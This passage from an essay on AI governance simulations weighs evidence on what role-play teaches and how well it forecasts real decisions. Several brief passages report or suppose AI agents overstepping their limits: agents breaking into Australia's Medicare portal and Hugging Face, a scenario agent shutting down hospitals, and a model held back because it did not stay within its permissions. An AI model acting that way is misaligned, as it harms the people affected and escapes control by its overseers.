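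Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The Australian case supports his first point. OpenAI told Canberra nothing for 83 days, so during that time the government had no warning from the company to pass on.

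The two sides have kept talking since. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as one they had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a looser version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A promise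 that one side describes in a television interview and the other describes differently would be easy to abandon.

The channel might still help with misunderstandings, even if it can't solve the commitment problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In the earlier example, China would then expect more than 5 points from waiting, so it would be less interested in a deal but would also have less reason to attack.

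A class could test the channel by playing the Osaka crisis with several groups and letting half of them send one 50-word message each way between Washington and Beijing. The American players could use their message to say that the attack was an accident. The Chinese players may not believe it, because the Americans could say the same if they had ordered the attack. They might take it more seriously if the Americans also offered to let Chinese engineers watch the company shut down its agents, since a government that had ordered the attack would be less willing to let them in.

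## What participants measurably learn

Half the groups in the Osaka crisis could send a message between Washington and Beijing. Comparing them with the other half would show whether the message changed how people played. To find out what the players learned, an organiser would have to assess them before and after the game.

### Five outcomes

A student in an exercise on an AGI treaty might enjoy it, become able to explain a compute limit, get better at negotiating, grow more frightened of AI, and decide to work on AI policy. People call all of these learning, but any of them can happen without the others.

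| Outcome | What would measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | An anonymous survey straight after play | Students can enjoy a game that teaches them nothing |
| Factual knowledge | Marked questions before and after, for players and a comparison group | Scores can rise because people have seen the questions before |
| Negotiation skill | A new negotiation, with a marker who doesn't know who played | Students are poor judges of their own skill |
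| Changed beliefs | The same opinion questions before and after, with reasons | The organiser may have persuaded students without teaching them much |
| Later behaviour | Records of what students did months later | The players may have been keener to begin with |

Most evidence from AI exercises so far is about enjoyment, such as good reviews and players who want to come back. For the other outcomes, it helps to look at subjects where teachers have measured more.

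### Simulations compared with lectures

In a 2006 paper, the political scientists Matthew Krain and Jeffrey Lantis compared students who took part in the Global Problems Summit, a negotiation exercise, with students who had lectures. Both groups gained about the same amount of factual knowledge. Krain and Lantis complained that "very few studies confirm our experiences (and convictions)" about such exercises.

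In *Outsourcing Learning*, Raymond (2015) quotes that complaint and describes similar disappointments in his own international relations course. In 2006 he used a Middle East crisis simulation, which took a lot of time and effort. The players' exam scores were not significantly better than those of students who had lectures and ordinary assignments. The players thought the simulation was useful, yet they gave his teaching lower ratings. He then designed a game about Europe in 1914. In both years he used it, average exam scores were no higher than those of his 2008 class, which had no simulation.

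Students were happier with Statecraft, a commercial online game that replaced many of Raymond's lectures in 2012 and 2013. On three survey questions, including whether his teaching had helped them learn, they gave ratings 20 to 40% higher than the 2008 class had. Final grades didn't differ significantly. Raymond argues that ratings could be as good a guide to learning as grades, because American universities inflate grades so much. That gives the ratings too much weight, since only 13 students from 2008 had filled in the survey, the reading list had changed, and his Middle East players had also called their game useful. The safer conclusion is that he replaced many of his lectures with a game and grades didn't fall significantly.

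Clark and Scherpereel (2023), in *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, studied a three-day European Union simulation in Washington, for which about 150 undergraduates a year research and play real European politicians. They compared students who took part in the simulation and also took a course on the EU with students who took only the course or did neither. All the students answered the same ten true-or-false questions early in the term and again near the end. They also rated their own negotiating ability on a five-point scale from significantly below average to significantly above.

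| Group | Students | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Gain | Change in negotiation self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and course | 86 | 6.29 | 7.31 | +1.02 | +0.18 |
| Course only | 35 | 6.11 | 7.34 | +1.23 | +0.29 |
| Simulation only | 18 | 6.61 | 7.33 | +0.72 | −0.06 |
| Neither | 11 | 4.82 | 6.45 | +1.63 | +0.30 |

The players as a group gained almost a full point, but students who only took the course gained slightly more, and the 11 who did neither gained the most. The players' gain is therefore not good evidence that the simulation helped. Eleven students are too few to show that doing nothing works best, and they started at about the score a person would get by guessing, so luck probably explains some of their improvement. Both they and the players saw the same questions twice, which may also explain part of each group's gain.

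Surprisingly, students who had spent three days bargaining raised their ratings of their own negotiating skill by less than students who had only taken the course. Perhaps meeting dozens of well-prepared opponents taught them how good an average negotiator is, in which case a student's rating could fall because they had learned something. Clark and Scherpereel would have needed to watch the students negotiate to find out whether their skill had improved.

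These students chose their own groups, and the groups without the simulation were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Other results are more favourable. Clark and Scherpereel cite a 2017 study in which interest in the subject rose much more among players than in ordinary classes, although in their own data the players' interest in the EU hardly changed. In 2005, Frederking found that students who took part in a simulation of American government scored better on exams. On balance, a simulation probably teaches facts about as well as lectures do, so a lecturer would need some other reason to run one.

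### Separating Model UN from its preparation

Delegates at a Model UN conference may have spent months preparing, which makes it difficult to tell what the conference itself taught them. In *Students' knowledge and perceptions of international relations and the 'Model United Nations'*, Calossi and Coticchia (2017) surveyed 298 Italian students before their training, after it, and again after they attended the 2014 National Model UN in New York, which could help separate the effects of the two. The training comprised 50 hours of lessons and 50 hours of practice, and the conference lasted five days. The sample was much larger than the usual one of under 100.

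Without the middle questionnaire, the researchers might have attributed the effects of 100 hours of training to five days of role-play. The study still had no comparison group, its students had passed an admission test, and Calossi and Coticchia taught part of the training themselves. But a third questionnaire is easy to add, and any AI course with a long preparation period could use one.

### World Climate and its computer model

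The evaluation of World Climate is much larger than that of any of these exercises. In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed participants in 39 sessions, each lasting between an hour and a half and three hours, across eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% returned usable surveys from both before and after their session.

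Participants form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall, and by what percentage a year. It also decides how much to do about forests. The facilitator types these pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model that takes about a second to calculate the resulting atmospheric carbon dioxide, global temperature, sea level and ocean acidity.

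In the organisers' experience, the first round of pledges always misses the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and often results in about 3.3°C by 2100. Many participants are surprised that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps rising after emissions start to fall. The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub, in which the water rises as long as more flows in than drains out. Suppose people emit 10 units a year while oceans and plants remove 5. If delegates cut emissions to 8 and removal stays the same, the atmosphere still gains 3 units a year. They would have to halve emissions to 5 just to stop the rise. The delegations then negotiate again, knowing how much more they need to cut.

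C-ROADS closely reproduces the historical record since 1850 and the projections of larger climate models. Participants who doubt a result can change an assumption, such as how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, and run the model again.

After the session, 85% of respondents recognised that people are causing climate change, up from 74%. The share who answered a bathtub question correctly rose from 33% to 50%, so half still got it wrong even though the session includes an explanation of the bathtub. To compare gains on different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. For the bathtub question, this gives 0.17 ÷ 0.485, or about 0.35, a small effect by the usual convention.

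| What the surveys measured | Size of the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Knowing that people cause climate change | 0.27 |
| Knowing its effects | 0.35 |
| Understanding the bathtub | 0.35 |
| Feeling of urgency | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.28 |

The evaluation had no comparison group, and participants filled in the second survey between a few minutes and several days after playing. It therefore can't show that World Climate works better than a lecture, or that the gains last. It does give some evidence that the game can reach people who aren't already enthusiasts. Gains were similar among people who had to attend for a course unrelated to climate, and Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained about as much as those who favoured it.

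Rooney-Varga and colleagues also report much larger gains among people who started in the lowest third on each measure, including 0.86 for urgency. That figure is probably too high as an estimate of learning, because people who give unusually low answers one day tend to give more typical ones the next, even if they have learned nothing. People who start unusually high tend to drop for the same reason, and average scores in the highest third did fall slightly on every measure that the researchers compared in this way.

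Participants whose feelings of urgency or hope rose the most also tended to report the largest increases in their intention to act, but gains in knowledge had no significant link with that intention. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence that information alone doesn't motivate people, and they may well be right. It also means a participant can leave more determined to act without having learned much more about the climate.

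The surveys recorded only what participants intended to do, not whether they later did it. In a follow-up study, researchers interviewed 12 students between two weeks and nine months after they played. According to the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative, the researchers invited only students whose sense of urgency had risen the most. UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action* reports that the students said the simulation made them see climate change as riskier, and that they felt more confident about what people could achieve together. These interviews may help explain how the game affects those it moves most, but they don't show how long the effect lasts for a typical player or whether the 12 behaved differently afterwards.

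### What AI players get instead

No validated model can estimate the effects of an AGI treaty the way C-ROADS estimates the warming that would result from a climate pledge, so participants in AI role-plays have to rely on the facilitator's opinion. A delegate who disagrees can argue, but can't change one assumption and rerun a model to see how the outcome changes.

A lecturer can still offer reliable feedback on narrower questions. A spreadsheet can show how many days a hidden group of chips would need to break the limit, or how likely five independent inspections are to all miss a violation. Students could change the number of chips and immediately see the result, as they do with C-ROADS. The lecturer should present any ruling about whether AGI escapes human control as an opinion, preferably alongside the ruling of someone who disagrees.

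There is also little evidence about what players of AI governance games learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that Intelligence Rising has effectively exposed participants to the complexity and uncertainty of AI governance. This is plausible, but it is the impression of people who designed and ran the game. In their study of the 43 games, they list a separate evaluation of participants, by Mani and colleagues, as forthcoming.

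The facilitators also noticed that over the years, players arrived knowing more about AI risk and became better at portraying different actors. ChatGPT came out about halfway through the period, so much of this change may have come from the news. A facilitator who compares players from 2024 with those from 2020 could easily credit the game for it. An evaluation needs to compare players with similar people who didn't play, assessing both groups at around the same time.

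The 2025 brochure for Simuvaction on AI quotes two former participants, one of whom calls the programme "life-changing" and the other "unforgettable". Organisers choose which testimonials to print, so these are weak evidence of how much participants learned. Students also receive a certificate confirming that they met the programme's requirements. The three-questionnaire design would suit Simuvaction well, because the programme's lectures, team preparation and negotiations take place in separate stages.

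Judge and Kollman, at the University of Glasgow, say their negotiation game helps students understand why collective decisions are so difficult. They base this on their own observations and student feedback. The effect is reasonable to expect because every group in the game has a veto, and it would be easy to test. The lecturers could give students the positions of five countries before and after the game and ask which agreements all five would accept. Students who had understood the problem should get better at spotting the country that would block a deal.

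### Learning or persuasion

Steven Adler titled his account of the AI Futures exercise *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A change of mind can be a sign of learning, but only if the person has good reasons for it. A lecturer can't tell whether participants have good reasons from a survey of how worried they are.

The problem is greater when the organisers want participants to become more worried. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, one of the two purposes of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI (existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future). Climate Interactive likewise lists a "compelling sense of urgency" among the things participants take away from its *World Climate Simulation*, and it can support that urgency with a tested model of the climate. Experts disagree far more about the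 danger of AGI, so a student who leaves an AI game alarmed may have understood a good argument, or may only be reacting to a three-hour story that ended badly.

Even sympathy for the other side is hard to interpret. Clark and Scherpereel counted it as a sign of empathy when students' political views moved towards those of the politician they had played. But after weeks of preparing to play a critic of the EU, a student's views may shift because they understand such critics better or because their own speeches convinced them. In a review of political science simulations, Baranowski and Weir warned that students' attitudes can change without the students learning very much.

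The AI Futures exercise allows an unusually good test of what participants learn, because its organisers draw the AI's goals at random. Suppose players put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% on average before the game, and that afterwards the average is 30% among those who played with a misaligned AI and 12% among those who played with an aligned one. The random draw contains no information about real AI, so it would not justify the difference of 18 percentage points between the two groups.

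An organiser might reply that players who met a misaligned AI saw how a takeover could happen, while the others didn't. That is a fair point, and the organiser could test it in the debrief by having each group read a full account of a game with the other kind of AI and then give a new estimate. If the gap between the groups remains, the players are probably still responding to the game they happened to play. Everyone in a session plays with the same AI, so the organiser would need results from dozens of sessions, however many players each one has. But the AI Futures Project already runs the exercise repeatedly and would only have to add two questions.

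This test would miss persuasion that affected both groups. If all the players started from the same fast timeline, for example, they might all come to expect AGI sooner. A lecturer can check for this by asking students to write the best case for and against AGI arriving early, both before and after the game. Someone who doesn't know when each answer was written then marks them. If students have learned about the question, both cases should improve. If only the case for early AGI improves, the session has persuaded students more than it has taught them.

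### Running the debrief

Judge and Kollman report that research on educational games consistently finds that much of the learning takes place when students reflect on what they did. This is a summary by two experienced teachers, and a trial comparing the same game with and without a debrief would be better evidence. The World Climate evaluation can't provide that comparison because all its sessions included a debrief. Whatever the research shows, a lecturer has a good reason to hold a debrief after an AGI game, because the designer has made up much of what happened and students need to know which parts.

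After the Osaka crisis, an hour could go like this:

1. Reveal the hidden facts (10 minutes). The lecturer shows every inject and private message in order. The Chinese team learns that an American company's agent had shut down the hospitals by accident, and that the analysts' 60% estimate pointed the wrong way.
2. Explain the decisions (15 minutes). Each team says what it knew at the time and what it expected to happen. Notes from during the game are useful here, because people easily forget how uncertain they were once they know the ending.
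3. Mark what the rules caused (15 minutes). Students go through the timeline and write D beside anything the designer scripted, F beside the facilitator's rulings and P beside the players' choices. Japan's deadline gets a D. A student who concludes that AI crises move too fast for diplomacy will have to explain how much of that speed came from the players.
4. Compare the game with real cases (10 minutes). OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so a government might have far too little information for months, where the players had too little time for half an hour. Students decide which of their moves would still make sense.
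5. Record disagreement (10 minutes). Each student writes down one lesson they accept, one they doubt, and what evidence would change their mind. The lecturer collects the answers without pushing the class towards a shared conclusion.

Marking in the third step can be difficult. If China refuses to believe the Americans, the players made that choice, but a message from the designer encouraged it. Students could write both letters and argue about which matters more. Judge and Kollman find that unexpected play, including ways around the rules, also gives students useful material to reflect on. For example, a team that found a loophole in a treaty clause could explain how it did so, then help the others close it.

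### A study a department could afford

Suppose a course has 80 students in eight seminar groups. The lecturer randomly chooses four groups to play an AGI negotiation game. The other four discuss a written case on the same subject for the same amount of time, with the same background reading. Everyone takes a test a week before the activity, a week after it and ten weeks after it. Then the groups swap activities, so nobody misses the game.

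The lecturer would need 60 factual questions of similar difficulty, divided into three sets of 20, so that no student sees a question twice. Different groups would take the sets in different orders, in case one set is easier.

To measure skill, the department would have students negotiate in pairs over something unrelated to AI, such as sharing a river. Some pairs would receive briefs that allow a deal and others briefs that don't. A good pair would find the deal if there is one and walk away otherwise. The students would also estimate the risk from AGI and write the best arguments on both sides. To measure later behaviour, the department could count how many students from each half chose an AI policy module the following year, although by then both halves would have played. It would be fairer to compare how many from each half signed up for an optional talk before the swap.

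One year would probably not be enough. By a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations, the lecturer needs 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)² students in each half. For a difference of 0.35, about the size of the gains in World Climate, that is 128 students in each half, or 256 in total.

Adjusting for each student's first score makes the comparison more precise. If first and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, the number of students needed falls by about half, to 131. But students in the same seminar influence one another, so each provides less information than an unconnected student would. If 5% of the variation in scores is between seminars, the number needed rises to about 190. At 80 students a year, the study would take three years. A single year could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more, larger than any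 of the overall gains in World Climate.

The true difference may be even smaller, because World Climate measured gains from before the game to after it, whereas the lecturer would be comparing the game with another way of teaching. Several universities could get an answer sooner by using the same briefs and tests in the same year. They would need to agree in advance which results count as success, and use markers who have no stake in the game. The main expense would be staff time for writing questions and marking arguments.

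## How far simulated decisions match real ones

A study could find that players learned a great deal from a simulation without showing whether governments would behave as the players did. The best evidence on that question comes from research in which people acted out real strikes, takeovers and border disputes, and researchers compared the results with what had actually happened.

### Acting out a dispute

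In 1975, Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called a meeting to mediate. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green disguised the countries' names and had university students act out the meeting. They could end it with an Iraqi declaration of war, an attack on the dam, or a Syrian promise to release more water. In the real dispute, Syria released more water, and nine of the ten student sessions ended with a promise to do so. Four of the eight experts who read the same material and predicted the outcome without role-playing were right.

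Green and J. Scott Armstrong have tested role-play on eight real disputes like this one. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports the role-players' results given below, and *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports the experts' results.

| Dispute | Correct if picking at random | Correct forecasts by experts | Correct role-plays |
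|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 10% | 29% |
| A phone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers disagree about building new steel plants | 33% | 36% | 59% |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25% | 18% | 60% |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25% | 31% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 38% | 75% |
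| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 73% | 82% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33% | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 62% |

The role-players did better in every dispute, while the experts did little better than chance. Experience didn't help the experts, since those with less than five years in conflict management were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions, averaged 31%.

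The advantage seems to come from having someone answer back. In *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), 48 pairs of people received the role descriptions and were asked to discuss two of the disputes from the parties' point of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles. In *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009), 33% of forecasts were correct when novices only imagined the roles, 31% when experts did the same, and 60% when groups acted them out. An analyst who tries alone to think like the Chinese government may therefore gain very little.

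Repeating a role-play also makes its prediction more reliable. The most common result across sessions was correct for seven of the eight disputes, all except the artists' protest. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them using a second, differently written description of the situation. A class that plays only once would get the wrong result 38% of the time if it were as accurate as the average session.

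### Reasons for caution

Green acknowledges that eight disputes are a small sample. He and Armstrong also advocate the method, and in 2005 he could find no research besides his own and Armstrong's that compared the accuracy of these approaches.

Researchers may also choose disputes because they ended surprisingly, which would make experts look worse than they are. Green checked for this by comparing the four disputes that game theorists had found easiest with the four they had found hardest. Role-play reduced the error by 49% in the easy group and 45% in the hard one, so hard cases do not appear to explain its advantage. But with only four disputes in each group, Green could have missed a fairly large difference.

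A more serious worry is that the researchers compiled most of the lists of options after the disputes had ended, so they may have unintentionally included details that pointed to the outcome. But the experts had the same details and barely beat chance, so such hints could explain the role-players' accuracy only if they helped role-players and not experts.

The football dispute is the best answer to this objection. Armstrong's group wrote the description from press reports published before negotiations began. In the role-plays, 60% ended in a strike, while only 27% of the people who gave an opinion without playing expected one. Armstrong published his prediction in a newspaper in July 1982, and the players later went on strike. Simulations of AGI need this kind of test, but the football dispute is only one case.

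Beating unaided experts is also a fairly weak test. A published *Comment* on Green and Armstrong's work cites Philip Tetlock's study of hundreds of political experts, whose forecasts were often inaccurate too. Still, role-play probably helps people predict how a small dispute will end, since the results were consistent across all eight disputes and the explanation is plausible.

### From a football strike to AGI

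Avin and colleagues, who rely on this line of research, also recommend role-play for problems in which people don't know their options well. But in Green and Armstrong's disputes, players had a list of three to six possible decisions and knew they would have to match their own decision to one of them. A government that learns a company is close to AGI might regulate it, nationalise it, sabotage it or do something nobody has yet proposed, and a forecast chosen from a list can't be right if the list omits the real decision.

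Armstrong expects role-play to help most when two parties interact, because a situation with many viewpoints is hard to reproduce. His evidence comes from Washington and Lee University, where students have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict the presidential nominee of the party out of power. Between 1936 and 1984, the students were right 8 times out of 12. Opinion polls taken at about the same time were right equally often.

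Players in AGI exercises also make a long sequence of decisions. Suppose they have a 62% chance of matching each real decision, and five decisions in a row determine the outcome. If the chances are independent, they will match all five only 9% of the time. The figure could be lower, since an early mistake puts the players in a situation that the real governments never face.

Finally, Green could check his descriptions with negotiators from both sides of the nurses' dispute, who cooperated with the research. The chief negotiator who commented on the material considered it accurate. Designers of AGI simulations can't check their descriptions with the president who will be in office when AGI arrives, and Western players already find today's Chinese officials difficult to portray.

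Some decisions about AI resemble the ones in the table, such as whether the US Senate will approve a particular treaty or whether a company will accept a particular inspection clause. These decisions involve few parties, have a short list of possible answers and will be settled by a known date. A class could play one through ten times, publish a forecast and later compare it with the outcome. This research gives much less support to a forecast of who will control AGI in 2035.

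### Students in officials' chairs

A 20-year-old playing the Secretary of Defense has never run a ministry or briefed a president, so the student may decide differently from a real secretary. In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested a version of this expectation by reviewing experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens. Such experiments change one detail of a situation, such as whether the country under attack is an ally, and measure how much people's answers change.

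Kertzer found a statistically significant difference between elite and public reactions in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12%. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that this result survives many robustness tests. Kertzer also concluded that many gaps in political attitudes have more to do with who the elites are than with their expertise. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) states more bluntly that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group.

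Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reached a similar result in five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All the groups were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

These findings strengthen the case for using students as stand-ins for officials, but they don't show that the two groups are equivalent. A study may find no statistically significant difference because the groups are alike or because it included too few officials to detect one. The participants also answered questions rather than managing a crisis with a staff, classified intelligence and years of dealings with the other side. If age and background explain much of the gap, a group of students still differs from a cabinet in both, so an organiser who can't recruit officials could at least recruit some older players.

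The role may change behaviour more than who plays it does. Armstrong had 83 groups in 12 countries play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, after the US Food and Drug Administration had recommended taking the company's drug Panalba off the market. None withdrew the drug, and 76% decided to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn had done. When he asked 71 other people what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose that course.

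This supports the use of students, but it also weakens the hope that decent people will run AI companies decently. However, the players were responding to a brief that put them on the company's board and asked them to act on its behalf. If a designer misjudges what an AI company's directors care about, students will follow the mistaken brief just as closely.

### Nothing to lose

A real president who ordered an attack on Taiwan's chip factories might lose an election, a fleet or a city. Players in a simulation risk none of these, and that probably affects their decisions.

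Some evidence suggests that simulated decisions can come close to real ones. Armstrong describes an experiment in which some juries believed that their verdict would decide a real case of academic misconduct at a university, while others knew that it would not count. About half the mock jurors privately thought the student was guilty before they deliberated, but none of the mock juries convicted, and only one of the 12 juries that thought the case was real did.

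He also cites a role-play of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. In the original, 65% continued to the maximum shock. Among role-players told to imagine the experiment was real, 80% did. Psychology students who only estimated the figure guessed 1%. The role-play overestimated obedience by 15 percentage points but was far more accurate than the students' guess.

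Jurors don't suffer for their verdicts, and Milgram's volunteers believed that someone else was getting the shocks, so neither experiment shows how people behave when they could lose their own job or country through a mistake. There is also no set of real AGI crises or nuclear wars to compare with the simulated ones.

The missing stakes could make players either more or less aggressive than real leaders. Nobody suffers the consequences of a simulated war, which should make players too aggressive, but nobody at home has to live with their concessions either, which should make them too willing to compromise. An organiser therefore can't correct the result by assuming that real leaders would be, say, a third less warlike.

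An organiser can test how sensitive players are to stakes. Half the groups could play for nothing and the other half for a cash prize of $20 per player, which every team loses if war breaks out. If the prize noticeably reduces the number of wars, the outcome probably depends a good deal on stakes, and nobody should expect it to hold when they are enormous. If the prize makes no difference, the organiser has learned less, because the fear of losing a city might still prevent wars that a small prize doesn't.

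### What nobody at the table thinks of

Thomas Schelling, who took part in crisis games during the Cold War, observed that people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however careful or imaginative they are. He considered this a reason to play games. An opponent who wants to win will look for moves a player has missed, so the player can discover something they could not have found by planning alone.

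An opponent helps only if he or she thinks differently. If each of ten players independently has a 5% chance of thinking of a certain possibility, the chance that at least one of them does is 40%. But if all ten have read the same forecast and absorbed the same idea of how AGI will arrive, their chances are no longer independent, and the group may do hardly better than one person. A trade unionist or an electricity engineer would probably add more than an eleventh student of AI policy. The animal advocates in Warsaw, for example, thought of a strike by vegan employees, which a group of defence analysts seems unlikely to have considered.

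Avin and colleagues say that role-plays produce "black swans", rare events with large effects that ordinary forecasting can't predict. They mention the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election and the attack on Pearl Harbor as outcomes that people might have called unthinkable, but these examples don't show that role-plays can predict such events. To test that, someone would have to record the strange events that players invent, wait several years, and count how many happened and how many real surprises the players missed. The number of missed surprises matters most, because a long list of imagined disasters can make people feel prepared for everything even if it omits the one that happens.

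### Why a played future feels likely

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. A simulation makes one future very easy to imagine, whether or not it is likely.

Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll showed that imagining an outcome can make people more likely to expect it. He asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. Carroll found a similar effect when he had people imagine a good or bad season for a university football team. Nobody in either experiment received new evidence about the candidates or the team.

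In 1991, Derek Koehler reviewed this and related experiments and concluded that when a task makes people treat a possibility as true for a while, they tend to become more confident in it, partly because they start to interpret the evidence to fit it. Explaining a different outcome tends to weaken the effect. Players in an AGI exercise may have to treat one timeline as true for four hours, much longer than Carroll's participants spent imagining an election.

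A detailed story can also make an unlikely outcome seem likely. Green and Armstrong cite research showing that people judging an outcome with several stages act as though their best guess about each early stage were certain. If an AI takeover in a game requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance. Players who have acted out all five steps may think that figure is far too low.

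Rewording the question may not make forecasts much more accurate. Green and Armstrong expected people to forecast better if they imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how many would end in each way. Students who did this were right 33% of the time, the same as students who just chose the most likely outcome. A debrief should therefore do more than ask players to be careful with probabilities. Players could write down their estimates before the game, then use part of the debrief to work out the most believable path to a different ending.

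The AI Futures Project nevertheless makes a good case that anyone who proposes an AI policy should write a detailed, plausible story in which governments adopt it. Writing the story exposes vague language and hopeful assumptions that a list of recommendations can hide. For the notification clause on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, for example, the writer has to say who in the company sends the notice, what the Secretariat does on receiving it, and what happens on day 31. It then becomes obvious that the clause gives nobody the power to stop the run.

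Anyone can confirm that discovery by reading the clause, so it is valid even if the rest of the story is unlikely. A scenario in which the treaty works deserves much less weight, because it shows only that its author could imagine success. Scenarios are therefore better for finding faults in a policy than for estimating its chances of success. The AI Futures Project's argument is compatible with Carroll's results as long as nobody treats the story as a forecast.

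### Warnings before Vietnam and COVID-19

In the 1960s, the Pentagon ran a series of political-military games about Vietnam called Sigma. Armstrong, drawing on the journalist David Halberstam's history of the war, describes how high-ranking officers used role-play to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail to achieve American aims and that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, but that both were worse overall than not bombing. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing, which began in earnest in March 1965 and failed.

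The advisers had been told about the games' results. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, took part in a Sigma game in September 1964, and five months later he recommended a sustained bombing campaign.

The officials had some grounds for doubt. A control team had decided how North Vietnam would respond to the bombing, so a sceptic could dismiss the result as the team's opinion. The officials also had no record of how often such games had been right. But they could have investigated the specific claim that North Vietnam would keep fighting under limited bombing.

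The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. In the scenario, travellers brought a new strain of influenza home from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The officials who had to respond, from federal agencies and a dozen states, were unsure which agency was in charge, and the country couldn't quickly produce enough masks and other medical supplies. The department had a draft report by October. At the end of December, China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and within months American hospitals were short of masks.

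The designers wrote a pandemic into the scenario, so the exercise didn't predict the real one. Its useful findings were the confusion and shortages that the players ran into, which later occurred in reality. Even so, an official who read the draft in October and believed it would have had only a few months to find the money, sign contracts and build up a stockpile.

Foreseeing a problem helps only if someone believes the finding, has the authority and money to act on it, and does so in time. The Vietnam warning failed because the people in charge chose another course, while even people who accepted the pandemic warning had little time to act. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors in a new wholesale market. They ignored the players' behaviour because it was so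 far from what they expected of real competitors. One of the company's managers later said that the role-play had foretold the future, as they found out to their detriment.

These stories also make games look better at prediction than they are, because people retell the ones that came true. If governments run 200 exercises on different threats and each threat has a 1% chance of arriving within a year, then on average two exercises will look prophetic, even if their designers chose the threats at random.

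People can also wrongly dismiss a simulation because real events turned out differently. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban's *Utopia or Oblivion?* mentions reports of Pentagon wargames in which a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably succeed. If a real invasion failed, the games might still have been sound, because their warning might have led Taiwan to fix the weaknesses they exposed. An AGI exercise that finds gaps in a government's plans should therefore lead to action as well as a report. The organisers could name an official to fix each gap, set a deadline and a budget, and check a year later what that official had done.

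### Company decisions in 2026

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising described their 43 games before the AI incidents of 2026, which allows an early comparison between the games and real events. Some of the patterns they described fit that year well. Governments in the games reacted late, as Australia did when it planned new reporting laws for 2027, after an AI agent had already broken into its Medicare portal. Cooperation in the games usually needed governments to step in, and the real incident channel between Washington and Beijing likewise came from a presidential summit.

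Matches like these are weak evidence, because almost anyone would have predicted them. Suppose governments have a 90% chance of reacting late if the game's picture of AI politics is right, and an 80% chance if it is wrong. Seeing them react late should then barely change anyone's confidence in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that companies in the game stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Finding the same pattern in real companies would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't easily see a company's internal priorities.

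Their sharpest claim is that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety, although some teams had paused development earlier in the game. A Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), seems to contradict this. According to the report, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

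OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, for a safety reason, at least for a time, which is more than any of the game's teams did. But the teams' final system was AI that would transform society, and a team that waited could lose the whole game to a rival. A company that shelves one version of a model can keep selling the previous one and try again next quarter. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so caution may have been the safer commercial choice.

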